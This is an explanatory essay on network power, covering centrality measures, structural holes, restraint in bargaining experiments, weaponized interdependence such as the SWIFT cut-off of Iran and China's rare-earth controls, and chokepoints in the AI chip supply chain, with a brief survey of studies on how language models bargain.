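The formula also adds up the effects of ever longer routes, and the sum settles on a finite value only if the absolute value of b is less than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of R. This eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which the number of routes grows with each extra step. In the line of five it is about 1.73, so b must lie between −0.58 and 0.58. Networks with more links generally allow a narrower range of b.

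Even within those limits, the size of b matters. Bonacich considered the measure's ability to rank D above F a strength, because people in D did get slightly more from the Es, where the original researchers had expected no difference. But in the line of five, D's score is always twice F's, so when b falls below −0.5 and both scores turn negative, D drops to last place. The documentation for the network software igraph, *Find Bonacich Power Centrality Scores of Network Positions*, shows the same reversal in a ten-person network. It warns that the scores are relatively unstable when b changes, particularly when b is negative, and advises users to have a reason for the value they choose.

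### Who should choose b, and how?

In 2011 the management scholar Simon Rodan read a manuscript whose authors had used the default value of b without explaining why, and he wondered how much the choice matters in practice. *Choosing the 'β' Parameter When Using the Bonacich Power Measure* compares scores from the two ends of the permitted range. The two sets of scores had a correlation above 0.98 in data on international trade and on a social circle in the American South, but 0.69 in data on the leading families of Renaissance Florence.

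Rodan's explanation is that the Florentine network has fewer links and longer chains. In a chain, a person with only one contact makes that contact strong, which makes the next person weak, and so on. In a dense network, many routes of different lengths join the same two people, and the routes' positive and negative effects largely cancel out. Rodan suggested avoiding the choice of b by using degree alongside two other scores, one from each end of b's range.

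Bonacich replied that the kind of relation should decide the sign of b. In the exchange published as *Comment & Response on Choosing the 'β' Parameter when Using the Bonacich Power Measure*, he argued that a negative b would be wrong in a study of school popularity even if it made no difference to the scores. He also rejected Rodan's description of the two ends of b's range as competitive and cooperative strategies. The parameter describes how status or resources pass between neighbours, not whether they like each other. College football teams, for example, are rivals, but a team gains standing by playing highly ranked opponents, so b should be positive.

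Rodan conceded that he had confused motives with flows, but he still had a practical objection. Suppose a researcher believes that powerful trading partners are harmful, sets b below zero, and finds that the scores predict profits. If a positive b would have given almost the same scores, the result supports the opposite belief equally well. The researcher can use theory to justify the sign of b, but may be unable to confirm it with data from a dense network.

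Bonacich also advised using the lower end of the range for power-dependence relations. In the line of five, this still ranks the Es first, but it puts D below F, contrary to the experiment. A moderate negative value fits the experiment better, but if it is chosen for that reason, the experiment can no longer serve as a test of the measure.

### Power over the powerless

Bozzo and Franceschet (2015), in *A theory on power in networks*, removed b and defined an actor's power as the sum of the reciprocals of its neighbours' power, so a neighbour with power 4 adds a quarter and one with power one half adds 2. Bonacich's measure with a negative b is a first approximation to theirs.

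Their equation has no solution for any of the three laboratory lines. In the line of three, each end's power would be 1 divided by the middle's, so the middle's power would have to equal twice itself. Only zero does, and zero has no reciprocal. In general, a solution exists only if every link can be part of some arrangement that puts everyone in a separate pair or a closed loop. In the line of four, a deal between B and C leaves A and D without partners, so that network has no solution.

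Bozzo and Franceschet's remedy is to give each actor a weak link to itself. With a weight of 0.15, one of the values they used, the favoured actors score about 3.7 in the line of three, 2.9 in the line of five and 2.0 in the line of four. Their shares in the experiments follow the same order. D and F are also in the right order, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6.

In practice, the measure ranks people differently from ordinary centrality. In a coauthorship network of researchers who study networks, only three people were in the top ten for both power and eigenvector centrality. Mark Newman ranked first for power but was not in the top ten for eigenvector centrality. It is unclear what this shows about bargaining, because the equation produces a power score whether or not the links compete, and writing a paper with one colleague doesn't necessarily prevent writing one with another.

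### Brokers and structural holes

The sociologist Ronald Burt proposed a rival account in which advantage comes from connecting people who would otherwise have little to do with each other. He called the gaps between them *structural holes*. His book *Structural Holes* (1992) identified information and control as the two benefits of bridging these gaps.

In *Structural Holes versus Network Closure as Social Capital*, Burt compares two imaginary people, James and Robert, who each have six strong ties and one weak one. All James's contacts belong to one group. Robert has contacts in that group and in two others, so his news is more varied and reaches him sooner. He can also decide which people to bring together and on what terms. Robert's betweenness score is 47.0, compared with 5.2 for James.

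Unlike the middle actor in a line of three, Robert, Burt's example of a broker, can profit even if nobody is left out of an exchange, because what he learns from one group becomes more valuable when he takes it to another. A broker may also play contacts off against each other, which is closer to Emerson's idea of power. But a broker who only passes on news has little power over anyone who can get it elsewhere.

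Burt's index, called *constraint*, measures how few holes a person bridges. For each contact, it takes the share of the person's ties that go directly to that contact, adds the share that reaches the contact through others, and squares the total. The index is the sum of these squares. Someone who divides their time equally between two contacts who don't know each other scores 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5. If those two contacts form an equally strong tie with each other, each total rises to 0.75 and the index to 1.125.

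The index does poorly on the laboratory networks. In the lines of three, four and five actors, every actor with two partners scores 0.5, although their shares range from about 10 points to 23. The index cannot distinguish D from the Es because it ignores whom their partners could deal with instead.

Burt reports that across five groups of managers, those with less constrained networks tended to receive better evaluations, earlier promotion or higher pay. But success may also bring managers a wider range of contacts, so these associations don't show that brokerage caused their success.

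*Reassessing Constraint's Meaning*, an article in *Strategy Science*, reports simulations of more than 80,000 networks in which differences in constraint came overwhelmingly from how many contacts people had and how evenly they divided their ties among them. Links between the contacts, which close structural holes, made little difference. Repeating two earlier studies led to the same conclusion. Brokerage may still be valuable, but much of the evidence for it may instead show the value of having several alternatives.

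Burt's original formula also included a term for how hard each contact would be to replace. According to the same article, almost all empirical research on structural holes sets this term to 1 for everybody, which removes the part of the index closest to Emerson's idea of dependence.

### Reading a centrality figure

A high centrality score is evidence that a company or country has power only once we know whether its links compete with or complement each other and whether its partners could replace it.

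In a natural gas network, a country's links can either compete or complement each other. A seller's links compete, because gas sold to one country cannot be sold to another. A transit country's links are complementary, because a pipeline in is of little use without a pipeline out. The same map can therefore produce two different power rankings, depending on which kind of link is assumed. Under Bozzo and Franceschet's equation, Italy is powerful in Europe's pipeline network because several of its partners have few other connections, while Norway is central but not powerful.

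Gallea, Morelli and Rohner (2022), in *Power in the Pipeline*, studied transit instead, using the opening dates of international pipelines in Africa, Asia and Europe. They compared each country's betweenness with how long its leaders lasted. To limit the influence of a country's own decisions, they held its direct connections constant and relied on changes elsewhere in the network. When a country's betweenness rose by a factor of about 2.7, the yearly chance of a change of leader fell by 5 percentage points, from a typical 20 percent. Other countries in the network were also less likely to impose arms sanctions on it, or sanctions meant to prevent war. The fall in the likelihood of sanctions of any kind narrowly missed statistical significance.

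Betweenness probably works here because a pipeline route is hard to replace. Gallea and colleagues contrast gas with oil, which tankers can bring from many places. But the score does not measure how hard a route is to replace. If the shortest route between two countries crosses a third, that country gets full credit even when another route is only one step longer and has ample spare capacity. A better check is to remove the country from the network, send the gas by the next-best route, and see how much the others lose and for how long.

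Complementary links can also be a weakness. An AI developer that needs chips from one firm, electricity from another and data from a third has three links, and losing any one of them could stop its work. Like the film director who must hire all three actors, it is in a worse position than you would expect from its number of partners. If it could rent the same computing power from any of three cloud companies, they would compete and each would have less power over it. A network map that records only who deals with whom would look the same in both cases.

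## Why do people in strong positions often take less than they could?

In the line F-E-D-E-F, each E gets all 24 points in every stable outcome. But when people bargained in this network in a 2001 study by Lucas and others, the Es took only about 18, according to Borch and Girard.

An E may have asked for 23 points and been refused, or may never have realized that 23 was possible, so the missing 6 points don't show that the Es were generous. Lawler distinguishes between an actor's capability, the tactics the actor uses, and the influence those tactics achieve. An average share measures the influence, not what the actor tried to get. A full record of offers would help to separate the possible reasons for a low share.

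| Reason for the low share | What an observer would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Restraint by choice | The strong actor passes over a better offer |
| Ignorance of position | The share rises once the actor sees the network |
| Slow learning | The share is still rising in the last rounds |
| Resistance by the weak | The strong actor asks for more, and partners refuse |

Researchers have mostly compared average shares under different conditions instead, so much of the evidence fits more than one row.

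### Not knowing one's position

Cook and Emerson found in 1978 that subjects' behaviour reflected the power of their positions, even though the subjects knew neither their position nor how much power it gave them. A person can take the better of two offers without knowing either. Ignorance of the network, which some experimenters hide from their subjects, therefore may not explain why people in strong positions take less than they could.

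Knowledge may still help, since the Es in Borch and Girard's experiment, who had full information, did better than those in the 1983 experiment. But even they stayed far below 24, so ignorance can explain only part of the gap.

### Fairness

Cook and Emerson also found that concerns about equity limited the use of power. If so, why does the middle actor in a line of three end up with 23 points?

Economists have a similar puzzle. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, start from the evidence that people exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not when two people bargain alone. They argue that some people care about equity and others don't, and that the setting determines which type drives the result. In the two-person version of their model, someone's satisfaction with a division is

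own points − a × (points behind the other) − b × (points ahead of the other)

Only one penalty applies at a time, and a is at least as large as b because people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

Suppose an E and an F bargain alone over 24 points, and a is 0.5 for the F. If the E keeps 18, the F gets 6 and is 12 behind, so the F's satisfaction is 6 − 6 = 0. The F would do just as well with no deal, so it will refuse any smaller offer, and even an entirely selfish E can get no more than 18. An E who dislikes being ahead may settle for less. Each extra point adds 1 to the E's satisfaction but also puts the E two points further ahead, which subtracts 2b, so an E whose b is above 0.5 prefers an even split.

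Competition makes it pointless to refuse an unequal split, even for someone who hates it. In a line of three, suppose the first end will accept a single point, and the second end's a is again 0.5. If the second end also accepts one point, it finishes 22 behind the middle actor, for a satisfaction of −10. If it refuses, the middle actor deals with the first end, and the second gets nothing and finishes 23 behind, for a satisfaction of −11.5.

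An F in the line of five can resist more effectively once D has made a deal with the other E, because the F's own E then gets no deal if the F refuses.

People may also disagree about what is fair. Neuhofer and colleagues describe an experiment by Hegtvedt and Killian (1999) in which high performers were more likely than low performers to consider their own profits fair. If people in strong positions similarly believe they have earned their advantage, they will see less reason to give any of it up.

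### Slow bidding

In a line of three, the actor at each end goes without a deal in about half the rounds, which keeps the offers rising. For the line of five, Borch and Girard report that under Friedkin's expected value theory, each F goes without a deal in 29 percent of rounds and D in 42 percent. The weak actors in the line of five therefore have fewer occasions to raise their offers than those in the line of three, and more successful rounds after which to lower them.

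Strong actors don't press their advantage evenly. According to *Responses to Social Exchange and Social Exclusion in Networks*, people with several possible partners demanded more from the one they had just dealt with, but not from those they had left out. An E who has just taken 16 points from an F might ask that F for 17 next time, but ask the excluded D for no more than before. Skvoretz and Zhang also found that the size of people's reactions varied with their position and with whether the network was strong-power or weak-power, so no single learning rate will fit every case.

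Borch and Girard's results help separate slow bidding from fairness. In the line of five, an E who became the middle of a line of three partway through a round averaged only 18.8 points, compared with about 23 for people who hold that position from the start. Concern for fairness should matter about equally in both cases, because a refusal is equally useless. The difference more likely comes from the bidding. In an ordinary line of three, the same contest resumes every round and offers build on the last deal. In the line of five, that contest arises only in some rounds and with less time left. The averages come from the last ten rounds, so early confusion is an unlikely cause, but the samples were small.

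An E who foresees losing the advantage may also settle early for less, as Buskens and van de Rijt assume in their theory. When they tested it on the data from the 2008 contest of ten theories, it did better than equi-dependence and expected value theory but worse than GPI-R, which assumes no foresight.

### Staying with a familiar partner

Cook and Emerson found that people became committed to particular partners and that this commitment hindered the use of power. Suppose the middle actor in a line of three keeps making a deal with the same end actor, taking 15 points and leaving 9. The other end actor can offer the middle actor 16 points, then 17, but the offers have no effect if the middle actor ignores them. When power was unequal, women formed stronger commitments than men.

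Lawler and Yoon (1996), in *Commitment in exchange relations*, offered the explanation of *relational cohesion*. People who repeatedly deal successfully with the same partner come to feel good about it, and begin to see themselves and the partner as a unit. In three experiments, the researchers tested whether this led people to stay despite an attractive alternative, give the partner small gifts, and contribute to a joint venture. Neuhofer and colleagues report that perceived cohesion encouraged all three. The gifts are good evidence of choice because the giver attached no conditions to them.

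But attachment is a weak explanation for what happens in very unequal networks, because the people with the most to gain from switching partners are the least likely to be attached. In *Network structure and emotion in exchange relations* (1998), Lawler and Yoon tested their prediction that frequent exchange would bind equal partners more strongly than unequal ones. They found that it did, and that equal partners were also more likely to stay together when a better alternative appeared.

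Staying with a familiar partner isn't always a sacrifice, because the partner is predictable. Lawler's later work treated this predictability as a reason for commitment separate from good feelings. Molm, Schaefer and Collett (2007) asked people to choose between relations that differed in material value and in what they called symbolic value, which grows out of a partner's steady reciprocity, and found that people chose mainly by material value.

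A study by Thye, Lawler and Yoon (2011) comes closer to showing restraint by choice. They asked whether people who compete in an exchange network can come to treat it as a group, and looked for people who shared resources against their own interest. They found more of this sharing among people in strong-power positions, but not among those in weak-power positions. People in strong positions presumably also had more to share.

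### Favours instead of contracts

Researchers can also keep the positions the same and change the form of exchange. In reciprocal exchange, where nobody proposes a split, a strong actor can use power by returning favours less often than partners do them.

*Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* (Molm, Peterson and Takahashi, 1999) compared the two forms of exchange, and Neuhofer and colleagues report that people used power less on average in reciprocal exchange. The results supported the paper's general reasoning but only some of its specific predictions. Powerful people gained more from their most dependent partners in negotiated exchange, but more from less dependent partners in reciprocal exchange.

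Trust may be one reason people hold back when they exchange favours. In *Risk and trust in social exchange*, Molm, Takahashi and Peterson (2000) found that reciprocal exchange produced more trust and stronger emotional commitment than negotiated exchange. Holding back may also build trust, since trust was greater where the partner had been steady and profits were more equal.

Resentment is a less likely explanation for this restraint. In a 2003 experiment, Molm and colleagues compared people in negotiated exchange with people who had reached the same result through favours. Those who negotiated held their partners more responsible for the result and were more likely to see them as untrustworthy and competitive. If resentment were the main check on power, inequality should have been lower in negotiated exchange, but it was higher.

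Lawler, unlike Molm, expects negotiated exchange to create the stronger bonds, because two people who reach an agreement have accomplished something together. Kuwabara (2011) tried to settle the disagreement by varying how much conflict the negotiation involved. Cohesion was lowest after competitive negotiation, higher after an exchange of gifts, and highest after cooperative negotiation. Experimenters who tell people to earn as many points as they can, as the South Carolina laboratory did, probably encourage competitive negotiation, so their experiments may understate how much restraint people show when they bargain with colleagues or relatives.

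Outside the laboratory, people often mix negotiated and reciprocal exchange. Two coworkers may negotiate over who takes which shift and also cover for each other without keeping count. When Molm and her colleagues combined the two forms in a 2013 experiment, negotiated deals within a reciprocal relationship produced more commitment and less inequality than negotiated deals alone.

### Why people rarely punish

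Restraint is most striking where people can harm each other. In Molm's long series of experiments, everyone could both reward and punish their partners, but people in every position seldom punished.

Molm (1997), in *The structural determination of power use*, attributes this to a difference between reward power and punishment power. A person with several possible partners uses reward power without meaning to, because dealing with one partner withholds benefits from the others. To use punishment power, a person has to decide to punish, keep track of when the partner has failed to deliver, and respond at the right moment. When Molm created conditions in which a structural advantage prompted the use of either kind of power, the two had equivalent effects on exchange. Punishment is therefore not inherently weaker than reward, at least in these networks.

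The need for skill and attention could explain why people punished clumsily, but not why those with a strong incentive to punish hardly tried. In *Dependence and risk* (1997), another chapter of the same book, Molm argues that they feared losing what they had. The people with the most reason to punish were those at a disadvantage in rewards. Someone who depends heavily on a partner might get more by punishing neglect, but might also provoke the partner into giving nothing. People who did punish stopped before it could influence the partner.

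Molm tested the role of fear by removing the risk of retaliation. *The effects of coercion* (1997) reports that people then punished more and that their coercive power had more effect. This test separates caution from principle better than most bargaining experiments do, because a person who objects to punishment on principle should object whether or not the partner can retaliate. Molm still concluded that norms of fairness also discouraged punishment.

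*A theory of coercion in social exchange*, the chapter that summarizes the theory behind these conclusions, limits it to negatively connected networks in which people exchange favours and can neither change the network nor avoid a partner's punishments. The theory therefore doesn't cover an employee who can resign or an employer who can write penalties into a contract.

### When the weak join forces

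A strong actor may also take less because weaker actors have formed a coalition, as they did in Cook and Gillmore's 1984 experiment. The researchers created the power imbalance by giving the relations different values, so the weaker actors could not remove it by finding more partners. They could only stop the strong actor from dealing with them separately.

Restraint is unlikely to explain the nearly even split that followed, because only the opposition to the strong person had changed. Individuals still received unequal amounts. If the coalition shared its half evenly, each member got about half as much as the strong person.

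Individuals can also resist. In the South Carolina session, the middle actor demanded 22 points and then 23, although people in that position usually have to settle for far less.

### Do language models hold back?

Researchers have begun to study bargaining between large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. No published experiment appears to have put these models in fixed positions in an exchange network and compared their shares with people's. But several studies from 2025 and 2026 gave one model an advantage over another, and the results look more like poor bargaining than restraint.

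*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) comes closest to Emerson's idea of dependence, because it varies the negotiators' outside options and time pressure. The models conceded more when they were strong than when they were weak, the reverse of what power-dependence theory predicts. Seven of the eight median prices were the same whether the seller was strong or weak. The eighth was higher for the weak seller, at $235,000 instead of $226,300. The strong sellers' prices alone don't show that they were being considerate, because the weak sellers behaved in almost the same way.

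Models may also fail to use an advantage they have detected. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave some negotiating models information about the other side's preferences. The models processed this information accurately and early, but it did not reliably improve their results, and the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. Requiring the models to specify a return for each concession made individual moves look more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient.

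Other models take more than theory predicts. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), where power comes from patience, buyers on average got more than their theoretical share, by 9.5 percentage points with a GPT model, 15.0 with Qwen and 21.5 with Gemini. The choice of model can therefore change how much each side gets even when their positions stay the same.

*Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025) found that language models trading resources behaved as Homans's propositions predict, but left the comparison with human subjects to later research.

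The clearest differences in restraint come from a setting without bargaining. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four models draw on a common pool, and in some versions one of them is dominant. When power was equal, every model tested divided the payoffs almost equally. In the most unequal version, a dominant GPT-4o-mini took 95.5 percent of the remaining pool and Llama-3.3-70B took 87.4 percent, while OpenAI's o3 took only 20.5 percent. All three models are more than a year old. Also, a model that leaves most of a shared pool to others may still demand a large share when it bargains with a partner who has no alternative.

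## How do states turn a central position into coercion?

A state can use a central position to coerce others by threatening to cut them off from something they can't easily replace. It can also use the position to watch what they do. In a laboratory network the experimenter assigns the positions, but many of the central positions in the world economy belong to banks, telecommunications companies and other private organizations. A state needs authority over such an organization before it can use the position.

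### Trade between two countries

The economist Albert Hirschman came close to Emerson's idea 17 years earlier, in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Hirschman wanted to explain how Nazi Germany had gained influence over smaller countries by trading with them. A country that can stop trade has influence over any partner that would suffer without it, and the same trade often matters much more to one side than to the other. Suppose two countries exchange $5 billion of goods a year, which is half of the smaller country's trade but only 2 percent of the larger one's. The larger country will usually find it much easier to replace its partner.

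Hirschman called this the *influence effect*, and it comes from other countries' dependence. As Barry Eichengreen explains in an article on interest.co.nz, Hirschman also described a *supply effect*, in which a country uses trade to build up stocks and shifts its purchases towards reliable partners. This reduces the country's own dependence.

*Interdependence in World Politics* (Keohane and Nye 2012), the opening chapter of a book first published in 1977, describes *asymmetrical interdependence*, in which two countries depend on each other unequally and the less dependent one has the advantage in bargaining. This is Emerson's power advantage applied to states, but Keohane and Nye pay more attention to time. A country's *sensitivity* is how much an outside change hurts it before it alters its policies, and its *vulnerability* is how much the change still hurts it after it has.

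Suppose an oil embargo costs one country 10 billion dollars a month and another 6 billion. The first can open its own oilfields within six months for 20 billion, so it loses 80 billion in all. The second has no oil and needs three years to arrange other supplies, by which time it has lost 216 billion. The first country is more sensitive to the embargo because it loses more each month, but the second is more vulnerable because it loses more before it can replace the oil.

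Keohane and Nye think vulnerability usually matters more than sensitivity in bargaining. When the Soviet Union bought large amounts of American grain between 1972 and 1975, prices in the United States rose sharply, so the American economy was highly sensitive to the trade. But instead of selling the grain to the Soviet Union, the United States could have stored it, sold it more cheaply at home or given more away as food aid. The Soviet Union's main alternative to buying it was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat.

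### Networks with hubs

The political scientists Farrell and Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that looking at countries two at a time misses an important source of power. Much of the world's money and information passes through a few *hubs*, organizations or places with far more connections than others. These hubs grew mostly without government planning, as businesses sought lower costs. Newcomers also tend to join the network that others already use, since a messaging service with 10,000 banks is more useful than one with ten. A rival service then has to persuade many users to move together, because anyone who moves alone loses touch with the rest.

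This helps explain why a central position can bring power here when it brought D so little in the line F-E-D-E-F. A bank that leaves the main payments network cannot replace it with a single other partner, as D's neighbours could replace D.

Farrell and Newman identify two ways a state can use a hub. The *panopticon effect* lets it gather information from what passes through the hub, and is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. The *chokepoint effect* lets it limit or penalize other countries' use of the hub. Britain could do both before the First World War. British firms handled so much of the world's trade, finance and insurance that military planners could see where strategic goods were going, and the government made plans to disrupt its enemies' economies through its near monopoly of communications.

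Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor *can* exploit its network position for a bargaining advantage. On this definition it is a form of structural power.

To use a hub, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions that are able and willing to act. If several countries share control of the hub, they may have to act together. The internet shows why domestic institutions matter. American intelligence agencies collected enormous amounts of foreign data because so much traffic passed through the United States, and the PRISM programme let them compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. But the government had few legal means of making those companies cut people off, and successive administrations believed that an open internet served American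 interests. The United States therefore used its position for surveillance (the panopticon effect) but made little use of it to deny access (the chokepoint effect).

### SWIFT and Iran

The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, or SWIFT, carries the messages in which banks instruct each other to make payments. American and European banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system that the bank now called Citibank was developing. They put the headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it, and nearly all banks had come to depend on it as a hub.

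Farrell and Newman trace the first attempt to use SWIFT for surveillance to 1992, when an international body that combats money laundering asked for SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could subpoena the data. SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia, which made the subpoenas especially hard to resist. For several years the Treasury secretly used the records to trace terrorists' money. Some Europeans later protested, but the dominant parties in EU politics quietly accepted the programme as long as the United States shared what it learned.

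The chokepoint effect came later. In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions relied on SWIFT. In January 2012 a campaign group led by former American diplomats accused SWIFT of helping Iran finance its nuclear programme. On 2 February a US Senate committee adopted language that would have let the government impose sanctions on SWIFT itself. In March the EU prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian institutions on the EU sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them.

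Disconnection from SWIFT cut off Iran's major banks, including its central bank, from the international payments system. Farrell and Newman argue that if the United States and the EU had only been able to close their own markets, Iran could have turned to other financial partners. Disconnection made those partners harder to use as well. In Emerson's terms, it both withheld a benefit and worsened Iran's alternatives.

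Iran's negotiators made ending the SWIFT ban a priority, and it became part of the 2015 nuclear deal. This is good evidence that the ban hurt Iran, but weaker evidence that it produced the deal, because Iran faced other sanctions at the same time and Farrell and Newman don't estimate how much trade Iran lost when it was cut off from SWIFT.

They argue that the United States might have struggled to act alone in 2012 against united European opposition, because SWIFT is based in Europe. That is less certain after 2018, when the United States left the nuclear deal and threatened to restore the ban. The EU resisted, but SWIFT still removed key Iranian institutions, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. A hub's legal home may therefore matter less than what each government could do to the hub for refusing its demands.

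### China's rare earths

In *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Farrell and Newman argue that the United States used chokepoints in finance, information and technology for over two decades without facing much of the same treatment. They argue that other powers now have chokepoints of their own.

The main example from China is its control of the rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90 percent of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, days after the United States announced sweeping new tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of these metals. In October it announced much broader controls. It had already restricted exports of some other metals in 2024, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of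 dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

| Announced | What China restricted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027, but China still bans exports of dual-use items to US military users |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | Exporters still need a licence for each case |
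| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some processing technology and battery materials, and foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The April controls exposed makers of electric cars, wind turbines and missiles, all of which use magnets containing dysprosium or terbium. The October controls would also have applied to manufacturers in other countries whose products contained Chinese rare earths. The United States had long had similar rules for semiconductors.

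Washington's tone changed quickly. In June 2025, the US government announced a "framework deal" with China. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio conceded that month that China had "cornered the market" in rare earths and put the United States in a "crunch".

After President Trump met President Xi in South Korea that autumn, both sides made concessions. China paused the October controls for a year. The United States halved a 20 percent tariff it had linked to the fentanyl trade, and suspended for a year a new rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Rare earths were probably a large part of the reason for the American concessions, but China also had tariffs and purchases of American crops to bargain with, so the concessions don't measure the power of the rare-earth controls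 alone.

On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by only two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) notes that the two governments were still negotiating a lasting trade deal. A short extension lets exports continue while China can still threaten to impose the controls.

This case fits the theory of hubs less well than SWIFT does. Banks use SWIFT because other banks use it, but a carmaker doesn't care whether its competitors buy magnets from China. The April controls look more like the bilateral dependence that Keohane and Nye described in 1977. The October rules for foreign-made products come closer to a chokepoint, because they would have given China some control over sales between other countries.

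### Finding a substitute

Using a chokepoint gives others a reason to avoid it, as Farrell and Newman accept, so Emerson's remark that using power means losing it seems to apply to networks too. They give several examples. Germany tried to develop wireless technology in response to British control of undersea cables. After Western governments threatened to exclude Russia from SWIFT in 2014, Vladimir Putin warned that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on", and Russia later showed interest in a payments system without a central authority. In 2018 Germany's foreign minister suggested that Europe might need its own payment channels.

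But the loss may be slow. A new payments system is of little use until many banks join, so each has reason to wait for the others. Farrell and Newman expect countries to stay in a network until staying does them more harm than good. They think the greatest danger to American power would be the departure of European allies, who benefit from the present arrangements but are also best placed to build an alternative.

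Keohane and Nye had expected the imbalance to shrink as more hubs appeared. Whether the rise of Chinese chokepoints supports them depends on what the hubs supply. A second payments network would give Iran another way to move money. China's hold on rare earths gives Iran no such alternative, though it does give China a way to respond to an American threat.

Market share doesn't show how quickly buyers could find a substitute. Keohane and Nye made this point about bauxite, the ore from which aluminium is made. The United States imported about 85 percent of its supply, but its vulnerability to the exporters also depended on how much time and money it would take to find another source or another material. The same is true of China's 90 percent share of rare-earth refining. Rubio's "crunch" shows that the United States was sensitive to the controls in 2025. If new refineries open elsewhere within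 a few years, the country will have been less vulnerable than China's share suggests.

Some goods, such as oil, have no chokepoint at all, as Farrell and Newman acknowledge.

### Why threats fail

Keohane and Nye warn that a country with an advantage may still not get its way. The weaker country may care more about the issue and be willing to suffer more, as North Vietnam was. It may also be more united, while the stronger country's government has to satisfy exporters who want the trade to continue. A threatened country can also respond by other means, such as war. When the United States exploited Japan's vulnerability to an embargo in 1940 and 1941, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

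A deeper objection comes from bargaining theory. According to *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (2009), being less dependent does not by itself give a country political influence. The country can trade economic concessions for political ones only if both sides prefer that exchange to bargaining over the economic gains alone.

Suppose a country sells gas to a neighbour at the highest price the neighbour will pay, then asks it to close a foreign military base. The neighbour is already close to giving up the purchase, so the seller will have to offer a discount. If the neighbour would close the base for a discount of 1 billion dollars and the seller values the closure at 3 billion, they can agree. If the seller values the closure at only half a billion, it will prefer to keep charging the full price, however badly the neighbour needs the gas.

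This argument is strong when the stronger side has already used its advantage to get a better price. It applies less well to a hub such as SWIFT, which is a cooperative run by the banks that use it and so has little reason to charge them everything its service is worth. Much of the power that comes from their dependence is therefore unused, and a government can use it without giving up any income of its own.

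Farrell and Newman chose their cases to see whether their argument was plausible, so it is hard to tell from them how often such threats work. Even the disconnection of Iran had mixed results. The nuclear deal came three years after the 2012 ban, and no new agreement followed the 2018 ban during the rest of Trump's first term. If the target refuses to change its policy, a ban can still make that policy more expensive to carry out.

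### Hubs that resist

The organizations that run hubs have interests of their own. SWIFT resisted requests for its data for most of the 1990s, probably because banks would trust it less if it shared their records. Technology companies worried about looking like tools of the American government. In 2009, a US official had to ask Twitter to postpone maintenance so that it would stay online during protests in Iran, and the request caused enough controversy that the government did not publicly repeat it.

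SWIFT gave in when the Treasury had a legal order and jurisdiction over a SWIFT data centre. The outcome depended on what SWIFT would lose by refusing, so the relation between a state and its hub is also one of dependence. A company can refuse more easily than SWIFT could in 2001 if it can move its servers or if the government needs its services.

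## Who controls the chokepoints of AI?

Advanced chips and the machines that make them are the hardest parts of the AI supply chain to replace, and a few companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States dominate both. Frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time, are easier to replace because several developers offer close substitutes. The United States has the widest authority over the whole chain, but it often has to work through companies whose goals differ from its own.

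### From lithography machines to models

Wood (2026), in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, uses "chokepoint" only for a concentrated point that wider systems must pass through and where a disruption does damage far beyond the point itself. A shortage of skilled workers doesn't usually count, because it isn't a point that someone can close, like a canal.

The clearest case in AI is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuits on chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial maker of EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never licensed one for sale to China. Chinese chipmakers can pass each wafer through older machines more times, but this costs more and ruins more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet produced working chips. The official target for producing them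 was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML itself depends on the German firm Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for its EUV machines and has no other customer for them.

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures roughly nine in ten of the most advanced processors, and the American company Nvidia designs most of those used for AI. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, so a large developer can avoid Nvidia, but TSMC makes those chips too. Samsung and Intel are the nearest alternatives, but a customer who changes manufacturer has to redesign the chip, and a new factory takes years to build.

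Cloud companies fill data centres with these chips and rent out the computing power. In mid-2025 Amazon had about 30 percent of the cloud market, Microsoft 20 and Google 13, according to Synergy Research Group. These figures cover all cloud computing, so they are only a rough guide to AI.

At the model layer, the gaps between closed and open models are small. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on one widely used index in September 2026 were closed, meaning outsiders can use them only through a service. The next four were *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the model on their own computers. The best open model scored three points below the leader at 60 percent of the price, and open models were on average about four months behind.

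| Layer | Main suppliers | Nearest substitute | Rough time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Older machines | Several years |
| Advanced chips | TSMC (manufacture), Nvidia (design) | Samsung and Intel; chips designed by Google and Amazon | Years for a factory, months or more for a design |
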